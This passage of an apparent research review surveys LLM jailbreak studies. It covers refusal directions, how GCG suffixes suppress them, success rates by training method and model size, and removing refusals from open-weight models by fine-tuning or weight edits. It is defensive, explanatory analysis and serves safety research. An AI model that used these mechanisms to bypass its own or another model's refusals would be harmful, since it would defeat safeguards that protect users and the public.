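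The refusal direction may help to explain how GCG's suffixes work. On a small Qwen model, a successful suffix weakened this direction until the activations resembled those for a harmless request, while a random suffix of the same length had little effect. The parts of the model that contributed most to refusal shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The analysis covered only one suffix on one model, so other attacks may work differently.

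Work from 2025 and 2026 has revised this account. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, of questions that lack necessary details and of tasks the models can't do. Each kind had its own direction, and some were almost at right angles to each other. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed how the models refused. Suppressing the safety direction removed most refusals of unsafe requests, but the models still refused 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

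*Minionese* (2026) describes two further revisions, both from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a jailbreak can stop the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. This agrees with the findings of *Any-Depth Alignment* and suggests that some jailbreaks work by preventing the model from refusing a request it has detected as harmful, rather than by disguising the request.

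### How much depends on the training method

If refusals were fragile by nature, the way a developer trains them shouldn't matter much. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen and colleagues found that it matters a great deal. They trained base models in three ways: by imitation of good responses, by imitation with written reasons for each safety decision, and by preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse responses. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

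| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that worked | StrongREJECT attacks that worked | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Imitation | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Imitation with reasons | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Preference training | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |

Preference training stopped nearly all the attacks, but the model then refused almost a third of the harmless requests. Training with reasons avoided that problem but stopped far fewer of the WildJailbreak attacks. Preference training also gave the lowest WildJailbreak attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B (21.8%) and Qwen3-8B (18.8%).

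The preference training used a different set of examples, so the method may not account for all of the difference in success rates. The attacks also used fixed prompts, and a search that adapted to each model might have succeeded more often. Still, the attacks succeeded 44% of the time on one version of Gemma and 3% on another, a gap that is hard to attribute to anything inherent in safety training.

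### Weak models and lenient judges

Lenient judges clearly inflate some success rates, as the October 2026 re-measurement showed. But AutoDAN still did far better than plain requests on Qwen3-8B under a judge stricter than keyword matching, so lenient judging doesn't fully explain the attacks' success rates.

The weakness of the models is harder to assess. Most of the genetic and reinforcement-learning attacks on open-weight models have targeted models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might resist better. Comparisons within model families give this idea little support. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *EasyJailbreak*, ran 11 attacks on models of different sizes. The table shows their averages next to *HarmBench* results for GCG and PAIR:

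| Target model | GCG | PAIR | Average of 11 attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 34.5% | 7.5% | 31% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 28.0% | 15.0% | 37% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 36.0% | 7.5% | – |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 79.5% | 58.0% | 74% |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 83.5% | 51.5% | – |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | – | 54.5% | – |

Success rates differ much more between the two families than between model sizes. The larger Vicuna model was no more resistant either, with attacks succeeding an average of 77% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter version and 83% on the 13-billion one. But all the attacks in the RLbreaker paper did worse on Llama-2-70B than on Llama-2-7B, so the evidence on Llama-2 is mixed.

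Much larger models aren't reliably safer. In Xu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B were on average about as easy to jailbreak as Mistral-7B.

These attacks can have high success rates even against strong models. Some closed models resisted most of them, but none resisted them all. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and places it inside another task, succeeded 68.5% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini, the most resistant model on average, and 79.5% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

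Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone won't prevent jailbreaks. A larger model still has to balance refusal against its other objectives, and its new abilities give attackers new ways to attack it. For example, GPT-4 answered encoded requests that GPT-3.5 usually couldn't decode, so the older model was safer in this respect only because it was less capable.

There is less evidence on the most capable open-weight models of 2026. The closest evidence comes from *RedDarwin*, whose evolved attack programs usually succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax M3. Those programs combine many techniques, so the results don't show how well a simple genetic search would work.

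### Compliance is not the same as harm

Most success rates measure whether a model complied. A compliant answer can cause harm only if it is correct and complete enough to use, it gives the user something they couldn't easily have found elsewhere, and the user acts on it. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic response as a success and did not score its quality or accuracy, although they say the responses often seemed informative.

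Ranking attacks by success rate can put the less dangerous one first, because not all successful answers are usable. For example, if one attack succeeds on 90% of requests but only a tenth of its successful answers are usable, it gives usable help on 9% of requests. An attack that succeeds on only 30% of requests gives usable help on 15% if half of its successful answers are usable.

Keyword matching can't make this distinction, and it is unreliable even at detecting compliance. When Zhou and colleagues compared it with human labels on 400 responses, it counted 40% of the failures as successes and missed 26% of the successes.

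Harm also depends on what the model can do. Even when jailbroken, a model with 1 billion parameters may be too limited to give specific, correct answers. A much lower success rate on a highly capable model could be more serious. Size may therefore matter more for the danger of a jailbreak than for its chance of working, and the many results on small models provide little evidence about that danger.

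### What someone with the weights can do

Qi and colleagues showed that very little further training can remove a downloaded model's refusals. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* found that changing the weights directly can also remove most refusals, with little effect on the model's other abilities. Llama-3-70B scored 79.9% on a test of general knowledge before the change and 79.8% after it.

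An open-weight model can give harmful answers more often than prompt attacks succeed against it. On Llama-2-70B-Chat, PAIR succeeded on 7.5% of requests and GCG on 36.0%. With altered weights and no system prompt, the same model gave harmful answers to 62.9% of plain requests. The rate was only 4.4% with the system prompt, so leaving it out accounts for most of the 62.9%, but anyone running their own copy can leave it out.

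Developers can make refusals harder to remove, but the known methods often require whoever trains the model to cooperate. Qi and colleagues designed a form of fine-tuning that limits how much training changes the first few tokens of the model's answers. In their tests on Llama-2, training on harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers to 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning but only 4.6% with their method. A company that lets customers fine-tune models on its own servers could use this method for every job, but someone with a downloaded copy can use ordinary fine-tuning instead.

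Prompt attacks on open-weight models still matter because many people use these models through a website or an app, where they can send prompts but can't take the easier route of changing the weights. If a company builds a customer-service chatbot on Llama or Qwen, prompts are the main way for the chatbot's users to get past its refusals, as they are for users of a closed model.

Attackers can also develop prompts on a downloaded model and then use them on a hosted one. How well this works varies greatly. Xu and colleagues took prompts developed on four models and tried them on three open-weight ones. The average success rate was 43.4% for the best attack but only 7.8% for GPTFuzzer.

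Prompt attacks are also useful for diagnosis. GCG still succeeded 19% of the time after Qi and colleagues' deeper training, so their method had fixed only part of the problem. A test with plain requests would have missed this. Developers need prompt attacks to check whether refusals generalise beyond the training examples, even if a determined person could remove the refusals altogether.

### Removing knowledge instead of refusing

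If a model never learns the dangerous material, a jailbreak or further training has less to bring out. Someone could still teach the model that material, but they would have to obtain it first, which is harder than removing a refusal.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried this with its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate but left about nine tenths of its original score. The previous model had scored 33%, so general progress had added far more hacking ability than the removal took away.

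One likely reason is that hacking draws on ordinary programming skills, which a developer can't remove without making the model much less useful. Removal may work better for dangers that depend on specific facts, such as the details of making a particular weapon, because those are harder to work out from general knowledge. But removing knowledge also prevents the model from using it to help a security team, whereas a refusal can depend on who is asking and why.

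Xu and colleagues' results don't show whether filtering or cleaning data before safety training makes models harder to jailbreak. The researchers list this step for Llama-3-8B, which had the lowest average success rate of the five open-weight models, and for o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were among the three most resistant closed models. But Llama, o1-mini and Gemini all had other protections too, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which the researchers list no such step, did about as well as Gemini.

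A success rate may also be the wrong measure for this approach. A model without the dangerous knowledge might comply with a harmful request but give a confident, useless answer. A judge that checks only for compliance would count that answer as a jailbreak, so the success rate could stay the same or rise while the model became less dangerous.
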